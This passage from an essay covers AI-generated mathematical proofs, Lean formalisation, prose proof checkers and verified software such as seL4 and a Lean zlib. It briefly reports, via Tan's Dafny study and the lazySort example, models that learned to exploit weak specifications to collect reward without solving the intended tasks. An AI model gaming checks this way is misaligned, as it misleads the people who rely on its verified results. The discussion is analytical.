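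He was right about that. The 76,000-line version that his colleagues posted five days after his announcement is less than 0.5% of the original's length. As Rubinstein notes, they also posted a "readable" edition, which is about four times as long as the compact one. The extra length is unsurprising, since a dense line of Lean can leave a great deal to automatic tactics.

### Does a proof that nobody understands solve the problem?

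In *After Math*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede (2026) distinguish two notions of proof. A logical proof is a valid derivation that a machine can check, while an intelligible proof lets mathematicians grasp why the theorem is true and use its ideas elsewhere. The two used to go together, because nobody could write an enormous logical proof without first understanding its main ideas. An AI system can now produce a logical proof that isn't intelligible. De Toffoli and Duede make this argument about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which they call an answer and not a solution. They quote the Clay Institute's reason for wanting a proof, that it "gives not only certitude, but also understanding".

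They see the opposite failing as equally serious. An example came on the day of the Riemann announcement, when the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on the same hypothesis without AI. The draft was meant for people to read, but about eight hours later Vakil added that readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

On 3 September, before either Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao (2026) had raised the more practical worry that an AI proof without usable ideas could spoil the problem as a source of further progress. Engineers and weather forecasters do not need to know whether the equations can blow up, so the problem is valuable mainly for the methods people develop while trying to solve it. The optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts (2026) argues in *This is normal bad work* that anyone who proves a theorem owes the field an account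 of which steps are new and which are well known.

A Lean file by itself explains very little. Whether an explanation can follow later is disputed, but the evidence from 2026 is fairly encouraging. Tao ranks the three results of 20 November by how "digested" they are. The Euler proof is readable. The Navier–Stokes paper has a clear strategy but is readable only in a technical sense and still needs proper writing. The Riemann proof existed only in Lean. Buckmaster and Alpöge had begun in August with an Euler proof for the easier case, with a force, which they could verify before they could understand it. Three months later they had a readable proof of the harder case. In May, nine mathematicians had also written an explanation of OpenAI's unit-distance disproof.

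Mathematicians have barely begun to explain the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Rubinstein's guide isolates one main inequality, a bound on a weighted sum over prime powers, that implies the hypothesis. It also works through the simplest case of the construction in full. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians attended a talk on the proof by the number theorist Jack Thorne in Cambridge, as Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports. Tao's first impression was that the proof uses the full power of modern arithmetic geometry and the Langlands programme, which connects number theory and symmetry. Even a good explanation will therefore be hard to follow.

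Some checked proofs, such as the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples, may never become much clearer. The Riemann proof is more promising, because Alpöge could say in a few sentences which older argument it builds on and what replaces the missing step. De Toffoli and Duede are right that the theorem's users need more than a certificate, but "answer" is too weak a word for a proof that contains a new idea people can already name. Tao's worry is harder to dismiss, because the certificate does not provide the explanation, and mathematicians have so far been recognised mostly for proving theorems first.

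## How far the success depends on formalisation

Lean certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone could read it, and the agents of AlphaProof Nexus compiled their files after every turn. Cases like these lend support to a common argument:

1. The strongest mathematical AI systems have used formal checkers.
2. Systems without a checker fail on hard problems, or produce proofs that nobody can trust.
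3. So formalisation is what made the success possible.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that neural networks need symbolic machinery, comes closest to making the argument above. But the thesis of his 2026 paper with Belle is broader, because they count a language model that runs code as neurosymbolic. A chatbot with a computer algebra system therefore supports their thesis even if it never writes Lean, though it is a counterexample to the argument above, which is about formal proofs. Tran, Mota and d'Avila Garcez supported something like the second premise in 2025, when they judged language models unreliable at formal reasoning.

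Other researchers expect AI to succeed with proofs written in prose. Liu, a mathematician at Stanford, helps build agents that solve problems and check solutions in English. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) predicts that agents working purely in natural language will keep producing breakthroughs.

### Four jobs for a checker

The argument does not distinguish between the four jobs a formal checker can do, though a system may depend on it for only some of them.

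| Job | How to test the dependence |
|---|---|
| Rewarding correct proofs in training | Does a model trained without formal proofs do as well? |
| Guiding the search | Can a model find the proof without running Lean along the way? |
| Catching errors | Can other checks reject the wrong proofs? |
| Convincing others | Do mathematicians accept the theorem without a formal proof? |

AlphaProof relied on Lean for its training, its search and its error checking, so in 2024 it was easy to run these together.

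### Proofs found in prose

In July 2025, according to Liu, an experimental reasoning model from OpenAI solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. It wrote its proofs in prose within the contest's time limits, and former medallists graded them for OpenAI. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think earned the same score, with official certification. A year earlier, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had together scored 28. Harmonic's Aristotle, which writes Lean, also solved five of the 2025 problems, so systems could reach this level with or without Lean.

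Olympiad problems are short and have known answers. In February 2026 DeepMind applied natural-language proof to research with Aletheia, an agent built on Gemini Deep Think that writes a proof, looks for faults in it and revises it. Aletheia produced a paper in arithmetic geometry without human intervention. In a study of 700 Erdős problems, it autonomously solved four open ones. That is a low rate, and many of the Erdős problems that AI solved that winter were easy. GPT-5.2 Pro's proof of problem 397, for instance, turned out to answer a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. Checking the proof in Lean could not have revealed this, because Lean has no record of which theorems are new.

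The First Proof project was a better test. Eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas from their current research, and experts judged the answers. They considered about five of the solutions from OpenAI's internal model correct, and a majority of assessors accepted six of Aletheia's. These judgments are less definite than a formal checker's because people had to decide whether the proofs were correct. But the systems found these proofs without using a formal checker's verdict as a target.

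The strongest case is the disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May 2026. Place $n$ points in the plane and count the pairs that are exactly 1 apart. Erdős conjectured that the largest possible count, $u(n)$, satisfies

$$u(n) \leq n^{1 + o(1)},$$

where $o(1)$ stands for a quantity that shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. An internal OpenAI model constructed sets of points with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ such pairs for a fixed $\delta > 0$, and the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that $\delta = 0.014$ works. The construction takes its points from number fields, using a Golod–Shafarevich argument, a technique for building infinite towers of such fields. The news site TensorFeed reports that OpenAI described the model as a general-purpose reasoner, with no search tools made for the problem and no specialised theorem prover. Days later Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos had independently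 found a slightly weaker disproof.

Formalisation can hold back a search as well as guide it. Nine mathematicians, including Sawin, verified and explained the argument. The Lean version came later and required number theory that Mathlib lacked. A system that could explore only what it could already state in Lean would have had to build much of that theory before it could test the idea.

A result with a Lean certificate may have been discovered without Lean. In August 2026 OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems, all with Lean certificates. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model found the arguments, people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then formalised them. Anyone who counts Lean-certified theorems as evidence for the first premise will count these ten too, although Lean was used only after the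 mathematics was done.

### Were the prose models trained on a checker?

A model that writes its proofs in prose may still have learned to reason through training in which Lean checked many of its proofs. OpenAI and DeepMind have said little about how they trained the models that won gold, so outsiders cannot rule this out.

A training reward can be automatic without being formal. If a problem asks for the number of ways to tile a board and the answer key has 34, a program can compare the model's last line with the key and reward a match, without using axioms or rules of inference. This check is much less reliable than Lean, since it gives full reward to a lucky guess or a wrong argument that happens to end in 34. Of the usual sources of reward listed in *Thinking Machines* (Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen, 2025), only proof assistants require formal proofs; the others are human preferences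 and tests that a program can run on code or answers.

Answer keys can't be used to grade problems that begin "prove that", because these have no final answer to compare. Either the skill a model learns on problems with answer keys carries over to proofs, or something has to grade proofs written in prose. Asperti and colleagues suggested training a model to estimate the quality of a proof attempt, as a substitute for the proof assistant that needs few resources. Its estimates would not establish that a proof is correct, but they could still guide training.

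*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train a judge of prose proofs without Lean. The judge learns to decide whether an alleged error in a proof is real and serious. If the proof is known to be correct, every alleged error is a false alarm. If it is known to be wrong, a second model with access to the reference solution judges each alleged error five times, and the error counts as serious if at least three verdicts confirm it. Reinforcement learning on these labels, which rest on human-written solutions and majority votes, made the judge considerably better, including on research problems it had not trained on.

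The successes in prose therefore probably also depended, less visibly, on answers that somebody could check. Formal proofs are the most reliable of several sources of such answers. Nothing in the record of 2025 and 2026 contradicts a weaker version of the argument's conclusion, that mathematical AI needed a good supply of right and wrong answers.

### What prose checkers catch

Nie and colleagues built their judge as part of OSVerify, a system for reviewing prose proofs. One component, the proposer, splits a proof into smaller and smaller parts and looks for possible errors in the whole and in each part. The other, the validator, examines one alleged error at a time, repeatedly classifying it as unreal, minor or substantial. OSVerify rejects the proof if enough of the verdicts on any single error are "substantial". The design relies on errors being easier to confirm than to find.

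The goal is to save experts' time without losing the rare correct proof. Let $p$ be the share of correct proofs among the candidates, TNR the share of wrong proofs that the checker rejects, and FNR the share of correct proofs that it rejects by mistake. For every correct proof that gets through, the experts have to read on average

$$1 + \frac{(1-p)(1-\mathrm{TNR})}{p\,(1-\mathrm{FNR})}$$

candidates. Nie and colleagues therefore fixed FNR at a low level and measured TNR. They deliberately used a fairly weak model, gpt-oss-120b, to imitate problems beyond a model's reliable ability.

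| Method | Putnam100 (competition) | Hard2Verify (competition) | FirstProof-Eval (research) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict on the whole proof | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Vote among 16 verdicts | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with the trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

Each percentage is the share of wrong proofs that a method rejects when it may reject at most 5% of the correct ones. A zero means that the method rejected too many correct proofs to meet that limit. If one research proof in twenty is correct, experts without a filter read 20 candidates for each correct one. Voting reduces this to about 14 and OSVerify to about 9.

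These figures somewhat overstate performance, because Nie and colleagues set the rejection thresholds on the test proofs themselves. The research set also has only 35 correct proofs, so the 5% limit allows just one wrongful rejection.

Even so, the weak model accepted about four in ten of the wrong research proofs. Barring a bug in its kernel, Lean accepts no wrong proof of the statement as written. But it cannot verify correct arguments that nobody has managed to formalise, which in May 2026 included the unit-distance disproof.

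With frontier models, OSVerify found nontrivial mistakes in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the preprints' main conclusions survived revision. OSVerify also served as the referee while another agent proved three open statements in the Langlands programme. Experts confirmed these proofs, which were produced without a formal checker.

Its most telling result concerns the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for more than 50 years. Twelve rounds of review by Claude and GPT models found no error in an early draft of an AI-assisted proof. OSVerify then found one, running on an older model than some of the reviewers. This is good evidence for the design and bad news for anyone who takes a clean review as proof of correctness, since a thirteenth reviewer may always find what twelve missed. (Liu is an author of the OSVerify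 paper and of the Manin paper, so an outside test would carry more weight.)

Other prose checkers also accept wrong proofs and reject correct ones. The agent in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* caught all ten wrong proofs in a set of 21 but rejected three of the eleven correct ones. In First Proof's second batch, ProofCouncil used one model to write proofs and another, the critic, to look for errors in them. Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026) report in *ProofCouncil* that the critic accepted a wrong proof of problem 8, which relied on a technical claim that the proof's references did not support. On problem 3, it rejected every version of a solution that the referees judged correct up to minor revisions. On problem 10, a critic with memory of earlier rounds accepted incomplete proofs seven times, while critics without that memory rejected them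 all.

Schmitt and colleagues later showed the wrong proof of problem 8 to the same kind of model again. The model flagged the weak point but recommended only minor revisions. It correctly assessed the size of the gap after it was given the human solution, but an open problem has no such solution. In Lean, the claim would have remained a `sorry`, however confident the model was.

Misreading the problem is a risk in prose too. ProofCouncil also tried 30 open problems from working mathematicians, 21 of whom sent back a review. None reported a false proof in a claimed solution, and five outputs were complete solutions. But two had solved an easier problem than the one intended, the same kind of error as proving an unfaithful formal statement.

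### OpenAI's release of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all produced by one internal model. Some of the manuscripts include Lean code. According to Leech and colleagues, the company claims to have fully solved 63% of the problems and to have solved special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722 (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). None of the three had Lean code. This could be read as a natural experiment in favour of formalisation.

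Published counts of how many manuscripts had a formal proof differ. On his Xena blog, Buzzard says that around 45% of the papers, or about 325, have some Lean code, and he also mentions 290 theorems with Lean code. Leech and colleagues say that 42% come with a complete certificate, which would be 156 of the 372 problems or 303 of the 722 manuscripts. They are probably counting manuscripts, since 303 is close to Buzzard's 290.

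About 38 of Buzzard's 290 "complete" manuscripts have Lean code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. That leaves roughly 252 manuscripts, 35% of the release, whose Lean code states the main theorem. In November, many of these had not yet been through all of Buzzard's checks.

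The withdrawals provide very little evidence. All three resulted from one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. About 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so a single random error would more likely than not be in one of them. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to a corrected citation. The mathematician Alex Townsend told Retraction Watch that he expects more errors to turn up.

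Even with more withdrawals, this would not have been a controlled experiment, because nobody chose at random which manuscripts to formalise in Lean. Arguments that stay close to the mathematics already in Mathlib are easier to formalise and may also be easier to get right. Attempts to formalise a wrong proof fail, so the error itself puts the manuscript in the group without Lean. Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published before some formalisations were finished, so that group would also include manuscripts whose formalisations were merely late. Readers may also look harder for mistakes in manuscripts that have no certificate.

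The release provides even less evidence about Lean's role in discovery. The same model wrote everything, so the release can't show what difference training with Lean would make. OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the results, so for the rest outsiders can't tell whether Lean guided the search or was used only at the end.

### The same model with and without help

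A proper test of how much Lean helps would give one model the same problems and the same budget twice, once with Lean available during the search and once without. Referees would then grade prose versions of both sets of answers without knowing which set was produced with Lean. None of the comparisons described so far varies access to Lean. All four of DeepMind's Nexus agents had it. Liu compares models with and without a prose referee, using a loop called Rethlas that gives every draft to a referee that has not seen how the model arrived at it. In one case, GPT-5.5 Pro alone gave a wrong proof of a statement about algebraic groups, while GPT-5.5 in Rethlas proved it in 44 minutes.

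ProofCouncil allows a similar comparison on more problems. It solved six of nine problems in First Proof's second batch, not counting problem 6, where technical faults prevented a submission. A single query to GPT-5.5-Pro, the model ProofCouncil used as both author and critic, solved four of the nine. But ProofCouncil cost about \$350 per problem, and the single query about \$12. Nobody knows how many problems the plain model would have solved with the roughly 29 attempts per problem that the same money would buy, or how well it would have picked out the correct attempts.

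These results suggest that a search benefits from an independent critic, even an informal one. It is not yet known how much better a formal critic would be. The difference probably depends on the problem, because Lean's exact error messages help most when Mathlib already contains the relevant concepts, and the unit-distance argument lay far outside what Mathlib covers.

### Convincing other mathematicians

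Formalisation has become hardest to replace as a way to get proofs accepted. Experts could check the unit-distance disproof, and graders could check the olympiad solutions, but the original proof of the Riemann hypothesis was far too long for experts to check.

Large numbers of proofs create the same difficulty as long ones. Nie and colleagues report a warning from the mathematician Henry Cohn in September 2026 that people who publish AI solutions without verifying them may shift a great deal of work onto everyone else. Three weeks later OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once. A prose checker can help specialists decide which of those to read first. For the manuscripts with a Lean proof whose formal statement faithfully expresses the theorem, specialists can believe the theorem without reading the argument.

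## What another field must supply, and how software measures up

The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis was convincing because five things were already in place. Lean's language can express the hypothesis, mathematicians accept Lean's axioms, and a kernel checks every step with little computation. Experts had also vetted the formal statement, and Mathlib supplied definitions and lemmas. Another field needs its own version of all five before it can use the same method.

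| Condition | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| A language that can express the field's claims | The claims never reach the checker. AlphaGeometry's first language left out a quarter of the eligible olympiad problems. |
| Agreed axioms, or an agreed semantics (a precise account of what each expression means) | Anyone who rejects a premise can reject the conclusion, and contradictory premises prove everything, as in Frege's system. |
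| A cheap mechanical check | Training has no reliable reward, and experts have to read every candidate proof. |
| Formal statements that capture what people care about | A valid proof establishes the wrong claim. |
| A library to build on | Short arguments become enormous, as the unit-distance disproof did in Lean. |

Building a missing library mostly takes money, and people notice a missing formal language as soon as they try to write a claim down. A formal statement that doesn't match the intended claim is more dangerous, because the checker still reports success when the statement is proved.

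### Programs as mathematical objects

Software comes closest to mathematics, since every programming language is already formal. To prove something about a program, we also need a semantics for its language. Defining one is easy in Lean, where a program is a mathematical function, but harder in C, where a program changes the computer's memory as it runs. In *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues treated memory as a function from addresses to bytes, then specified how C stores each type of data in those bytes.

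They illustrate the benefit with a fragment of C:

```c
if (x < y) z = x/y; else z = y/x;
```

Two tests, with $x = 4, y = 2$ and $x = 8, y = 16$, together run every part of this code, and both pass. But the code divides by zero when $x = 0, y = -1$ and when $x = -1, y = 0$. A proof has to cover every pair of numbers, so anyone trying to prove that the divisor is never zero will get stuck on these cases and discover the bug.

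Turing's theorem rules out an algorithm that does this for every program, but not proofs about particular programs.

Current tools still lack a usable semantics for some parts of programming languages. In *AutoSpec*, Li and Wang (2026) translate Rust programs into Lean with a tool that has no model of floating-point numbers, the rounded numbers that computers use, so they substitute exact rational or real numbers. In exact arithmetic $0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3$, but on a computer the sum is usually slightly larger. As they acknowledge, their proofs about numerical programs therefore cover an idealised calculation without rounding errors. This gap can be closed, because the rounding rules are a published standard and John Harrison was already verifying floating-point arithmetic in the 1990s.

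### What should a sorting program do?

A specification is the formal statement of what a program is supposed to do. For a program that sorts a list of numbers, the obvious specification is that the output is in order. The following program satisfies it:

```lean
def lazySort (_ : List ℕ) : List ℕ := []

theorem lazySort_ordered (l : List ℕ) :
    (lazySort l).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) :=
  List.Pairwise.nil
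```

`lazySort` ignores its input and returns the empty list. `Pairwise (· ≤ ·)` means that each number is less than or equal to every later one. The empty list satisfies this because it has no numbers.

We could require the output to be as long as the input, but then a program could return a list of zeros. If we also require the same numbers to appear, ignoring repetitions, a program could still turn $[3, 1, 3]$ into $[1, 1, 3]$. Every number has to occur exactly as often in the output as in the input, so the specification needs two parts: for every list $l$,

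$$\mathrm{sort}(l) \text{ is in order} \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{sort}(l) \text{ is a rearrangement of } l.$$

This leaves only one possible output for numbers but may leave several for other data. A program that sorts people by age can list two thirty-year-olds in either order, which matters if the user expects them to stay in their original order. The specification also has no time limit, so a program that tries one rearrangement after another satisfies it, although a list of 20 different numbers has about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ rearrangements.

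A programmer would notice `lazySort` at once, but a training procedure that rewards every accepted proof would reinforce it. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) reports this problem in models trained to write programs in Dafny, a language with an automatic proof checker. The reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, partly because the models had learned to exploit weak specifications instead of solving the intended problems. In a second experiment, Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let the model revise its work over several turns, and the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The experiments differ in more than the filtering, so we can't tell how much of the first gain was spurious.

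### What seL4 cost to verify by hand

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls memory and decides which program runs next. (It is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant.) Klein and colleagues used Isabelle to prove that its C code always follows a specification of what it should do.

The system has three descriptions, each more detailed than the last. For choosing the next task, for example, the abstract specification allows any task that is ready to run, or an idle state. The second description specifies that tasks take turns within each priority level. The C code implements this rule with pointers and queues.

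To connect two levels, the team defined a relation $R$ between states $\sigma$ of the more abstract description and states $s$ of the more concrete one. They then proved that every concrete step has an abstract counterpart:

$$R(\sigma, s) \text{ and } s \to s' \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{there is a } \sigma' \text{ with } \sigma \to \sigma' \text{ and } R(\sigma', s').$$

So if the two descriptions start in matching states, the C code can never do anything that the abstract specification forbids.

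Designing and writing the system took about 30 person-months. Proving its 7,500 lines of C correct took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle. Nine of those person-years went into tools and libraries, and the team expected that reusing them would reduce a similar proof for another microkernel to six person-years.

The last stage of the proof, from the detailed specification to the C code, uncovered 160 bugs. Testing and other methods had found only 16 of them.

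Changing verified software also took a lot of work. One added feature changed less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions used throughout the proof, and repairing the proof took about a person-year. A simple new system call took a day to write and less than a week to verify.

The CompCert compiler for C, which also has a proof of correctness, provides independent evidence that such proofs work. The seL4 website quotes researchers who tested compilers with random programs. CompCert was the only one in which they could not find a case of wrong output code, even after six years of processor time.

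### AI proofs about programs

In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura (February 2026) pointed to a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic's agents had written in two weeks for under $20,000. Unlike CompCert, it had no proof of correctness. AI had made code cheap, which raised the question of whether it could also make proofs cheap.

By July, AI could write some of the hardest proofs in program verification. Iris is a Coq library for reasoning about programs that share memory between tasks running at the same time. A single lemma can take an expert days, because the proof has to cover every order in which the tasks might act. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) gave Claude Code, a general programming agent, up to 30 attempts at each lemma, with Coq's error messages as feedback. It proved all 4,257 lemmas in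 Iris's four core modules and another 217 about Rust's standard libraries. Earlier AI provers for Coq had proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems in mostly easier collections.

This result overstates what the agent could do with new software. Experts had already divided the work into lemmas and ordered them sensibly. Their proofs had also been public for years, so the model may have seen some of them in training.

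An individual can now take on smaller projects with new code. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a decompression program in Lean whose decoding depends on a table with several subtle properties. Language models proved these properties in about 20 minutes, for a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. They first had to rewrite some of the code to make it easier to reason about, and the finished program ran ten times slower than the standard one.

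The benchmarks for this work differ in how much they give the model. In *CLEVER* (2025) the model gets a description in prose and has to write the specification as well as the program and its proof. It must also prove its specification equivalent to a hidden one written by people, which would expose the mistake in the sorting example. *VERINA* (2025) also covers specifications, programs and proofs. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) supplies the specification. *AlgoVeri* (2026) uses the same classical algorithms in Lean and two other languages. Li and Wang supply both the Rust program and its specification, so only the proof is missing. They compare the best results in Lean:

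| Benchmark | Tasks | Best model | Limit per task | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CLEVER* | 161 | Claude 3.7 | 600 seconds | 8.7% |
| *VERINA* | 189 | OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini | 1 attempt | 3.2% |
| *A benchmark for vericoding* | 2,361 | GPT-5 | 5 attempts | 17.9% |
| *AlgoVeri* | 77 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 8 rounds | 11.7% |
| AutoSpec, by Li and Wang | 159 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 100 tool calls | 73.0% |

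The last row combines an easier task with a newer model and far more interaction with Lean, so the table doesn't show how fast the field has improved. AutoSpec provides a more informative comparison. With the same tools and limit, Claude Opus 4.5 proved 3.8% of the specifications and Opus 5.5 proved 73.0%. The next best of the eight agents, using GPT-6 Sol, proved 18.9%.

Opus 5.5 solved 89% of the smaller programs, which average 87 lines of Rust, but only half of the larger ones, which average 289. Much of the effort went into loops. Proving something about a loop requires an invariant, a statement that is true before every round and implies the desired result at the end. For a program that sorts by inserting one number at a time, the invariant is that the numbers inserted so far are in order and the whole list is still a rearrangement of the input. The agent has to invent the invariant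 because the program's text doesn't contain it.

Even 289 lines is tiny for commercial software. *P³* (2026) notes that most Lean benchmarks test single, self-contained functions, whereas real libraries have many functions that share data and depend on each other. Tan's tests on an actual cryptography library gave weak results, and *RAIN* (2026) reports that maintaining proofs about large systems still takes a lot of expert work. Mathlib helps little with such proofs because each large system has its own data structures and conventions. General libraries for computer science are less developed than Mathlib. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, presents one such library, CSLib, and a project to verify the Signal messaging protocol and its Rust code.

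### What happened when someone attacked a verified program

Early in 2026 a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved the new version correct. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, says this "was not expected to be possible yet". One of the main theorems is that for any data smaller than a gigabyte,

$$\mathrm{decompress}(\mathrm{compress}(\mathit{data})) = \mathit{data}.$$

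By itself, this is another incomplete specification, because two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. The project also includes proofs about the compression format, and the program passed zlib's test suite.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the program with 105 million runs on malformed and random input. The runs exposed no memory errors in the verified code, but they did lead to two bugs elsewhere. The part that reads archive files had no proofs at all, and a file of 156 bytes could crash it by claiming to contain several exabytes. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on. To store $n$ bytes, the runtime reserved $24 + n$ bytes of memory, but for extremely large $n$ this sum wrapped around to a small number. The program could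 then write far beyond the memory it had reserved.

### Must anyone read the proof?

Long before these results, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that proving programs correct could never work. They rejected Hilbert's and Russell's picture of mathematics as formal deduction. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem, they argued, because colleagues discuss its proof, simplify it, generalise it and use it elsewhere, and nobody would do this for the proof of a program. They imagined a programmer who submits 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof that no one will read.

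They also thought such a verifier was impossible, because some short statements have only immensely long proofs. They predicted that even if it existed, it would answer "NOT VERIFIED" for every real program, since everything people make on that scale has flaws.

Leslie Lamport replied in the same journal with a *Letter to the Editor*. He later wrote that the paper made excellent observations but presented only two options, sensible engineering without verification and a naive belief in verification. seL4 has since refuted the prediction for one system of moderate size, with about 27 lines of proof for each verified line of C. The argument from long proofs has the same weakness as Dean and Naibo's, because it concerns the worst case and programmers don't choose their programs to be as hard as possible.

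Easily produced machine proofs remove the objection that nobody will read them, because once a small checker has accepted a proof, reading it adds insight but little certainty. They also remove much of the objection about labour, at least for small programs.

Their argument about specifications still holds. People's requirements are informal, so the step from a requirement to a formal specification must be informal too, and no proof can cover it. Specifications of real systems are also long and keep changing. The payroll of the French railways, for example, had more than 3,000 pay rates. An AI system might repair the proof overnight whenever a rate changes, but someone still has to decide the new rate and check that the specification contains it.

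De Millo and colleagues added that a proof is worth little unless the program and the specification have independent origins. This matters more when AI writes both. Syme (2026), in *Lean Squad*, describes agents that study existing code, write specifications and prove theorems with almost no human help. The agents produced over 1,200 theorems about three codebases and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot, so such specifications are useful. But an agent that infers a program's purpose from its code may also turn a mistake into a requirement. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes a related weakness in a system that takes its specifications from existing test programs. Each specification covers only the sequence of calls that the test makes.

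### Can a correct program still do the wrong thing?

On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals. Smith (1985) argues in *The Limits of Correctness* that a proof of correctness would not have prevented this. The designers had worked from a simplified model of the world that left out the moon, and would have written the specification using the same model.

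Smith concludes that these proofs establish only "relative consistency", meaning that one formal description agrees with another. For example, a program meant to split a number $C$ into factors $A$ and $B$ satisfies the specification $A \times B = C$ even if it always returns 1 and $C$. If we rule out 1, it can still return $-1$ and $-C$.

Proving that two descriptions agree is still useful, as the 160 bugs in seL4 show, and Smith thought that even attempting such proofs was useful. But making proofs easier to produce does not improve the model. How much this matters depends on the program. The input of a compression program is a sequence of bytes, so the model leaves out almost nothing that affects the result, whereas a program that interprets radar signals needs a model of the sky. The engineer Nancy Leveson, whom egdaylight quotes on the blog Dijkstra's Cry, attributes virtually all accidents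 involving software to unsafe requirements. If she is right, easier proofs will prevent many software crashes and break-ins but few of these accidents.

### Can a proof guarantee what a physical computer does?

The philosopher James Fetzer made a more radical objection in *Program verification* (1988). He distinguishes algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which cause events in a physical machine. We can prove theorems about algorithms, but we know how a machine behaves only from experience, so in his view a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

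Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, argues that it is possible to verify programs because every program satisfies a specification equivalent to "true". This refutes the claim that verification is literally impossible, but it relies on a specification even weaker than the one for `lazySort`. Fetzer was concerned with guarantees about performance.

Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, gives a better reply. He treats verification as applied mathematics, in which we prove theorems about a model of the computer and rely on experience to support the claim that the actual computer fits it. Engineers do the same when they calculate the load on a bridge. Computers are an unusually favourable case because people designed them to behave like their models. Barwise agrees with Fetzer that no proof can establish that a computer fits its model, and he warns against confusing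 a model with the thing it represents.

The overflow in Lean's runtime is an example of that confusion. The proofs about the compression program relied on the runtime working as intended, and it did not. Making proofs easier to produce reduces such risks, because people can then verify runtimes and compilers as well. It cannot remove Fetzer's objection, because the last verified layer still runs on a chip, and engineers have to test whether the chip works.

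## Physics, law and other fields without an agreed formal language

Hilbert wanted to use the axiomatic method far beyond mathematics. The sixth of the 23 problems he presented in Paris in 1900 was to find axioms for the parts of physics that rely heavily on mathematics, as he had just done for geometry. Corry, in *Hilbert's 6th Problem*, shows that Hilbert returned to this goal repeatedly from 1894 or earlier until 1932. He regarded geometry as a science with empirical content, so it was natural to extend the method to physics next.

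In "Axiomatic Thinking", a lecture he gave in Zurich on 11 September 1917, Hilbert described a theory as a framework of concepts in which a few propositions are enough to derive the rest, as Maxwell's equations are in electrodynamics. His examples also included psychophysics and the theory of money. He ended by claiming that the axiomatic method covers any object of scientific thought "as soon as it is ripe for theory building" (quoted in *Quantum theory and functional analysis*, 2019). Ferreira, Kahle and Sommaruga (2022) reprint the lecture in *Axiomatic Thinking I* and describe the formal logic of Hilbert's school as at best one technical ingredient of this much larger project.

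In 1905 Hilbert compared science to a building whose occupants first make comfortable rooms and strengthen the foundations only when cracks appear. He also accepted that axioms for physics might turn out to be inconsistent and need replacing. A physicist can use the axiomatic method in this sense while writing ordinary prose, but a proof checker can't check that work until someone has defined every term in a formal language.

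### Physics and chemistry in Lean

Physicists have no agreed set of axioms for their whole subject, and Physlib, the main Lean library for physics, isn't meant to supply one. Contributors choose a starting point, such as the equations of a particular model, and prove what follows from it. In *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*, Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026) recommend writing physical assumptions as hypotheses of each theorem. Declaring them as new Lean axioms could make the system inconsistent. A physicist who rejects an assumption can still accept the theorem, because it only states what would follow if the assumption held.

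According to *AxQM* (2026), the library has results in classical mechanics, relativity, condensed matter, quantum field theory and string theory. *AxQM* is a set of Lean problems built from the exercises in Nielsen and Chuang's textbook on quantum computing.

In chemistry, *Formalizing Chemical Physics using the Lean Theorem Prover* (2022) begins with Langmuir's model of how gas molecules stick to a surface. Let $\theta$ be the fraction of the surface that is covered and $p$ the pressure. Molecules arrive at the rate $a\,p\,(1-\theta)$ and leave at the rate $b\,\theta$. When the two rates are equal,

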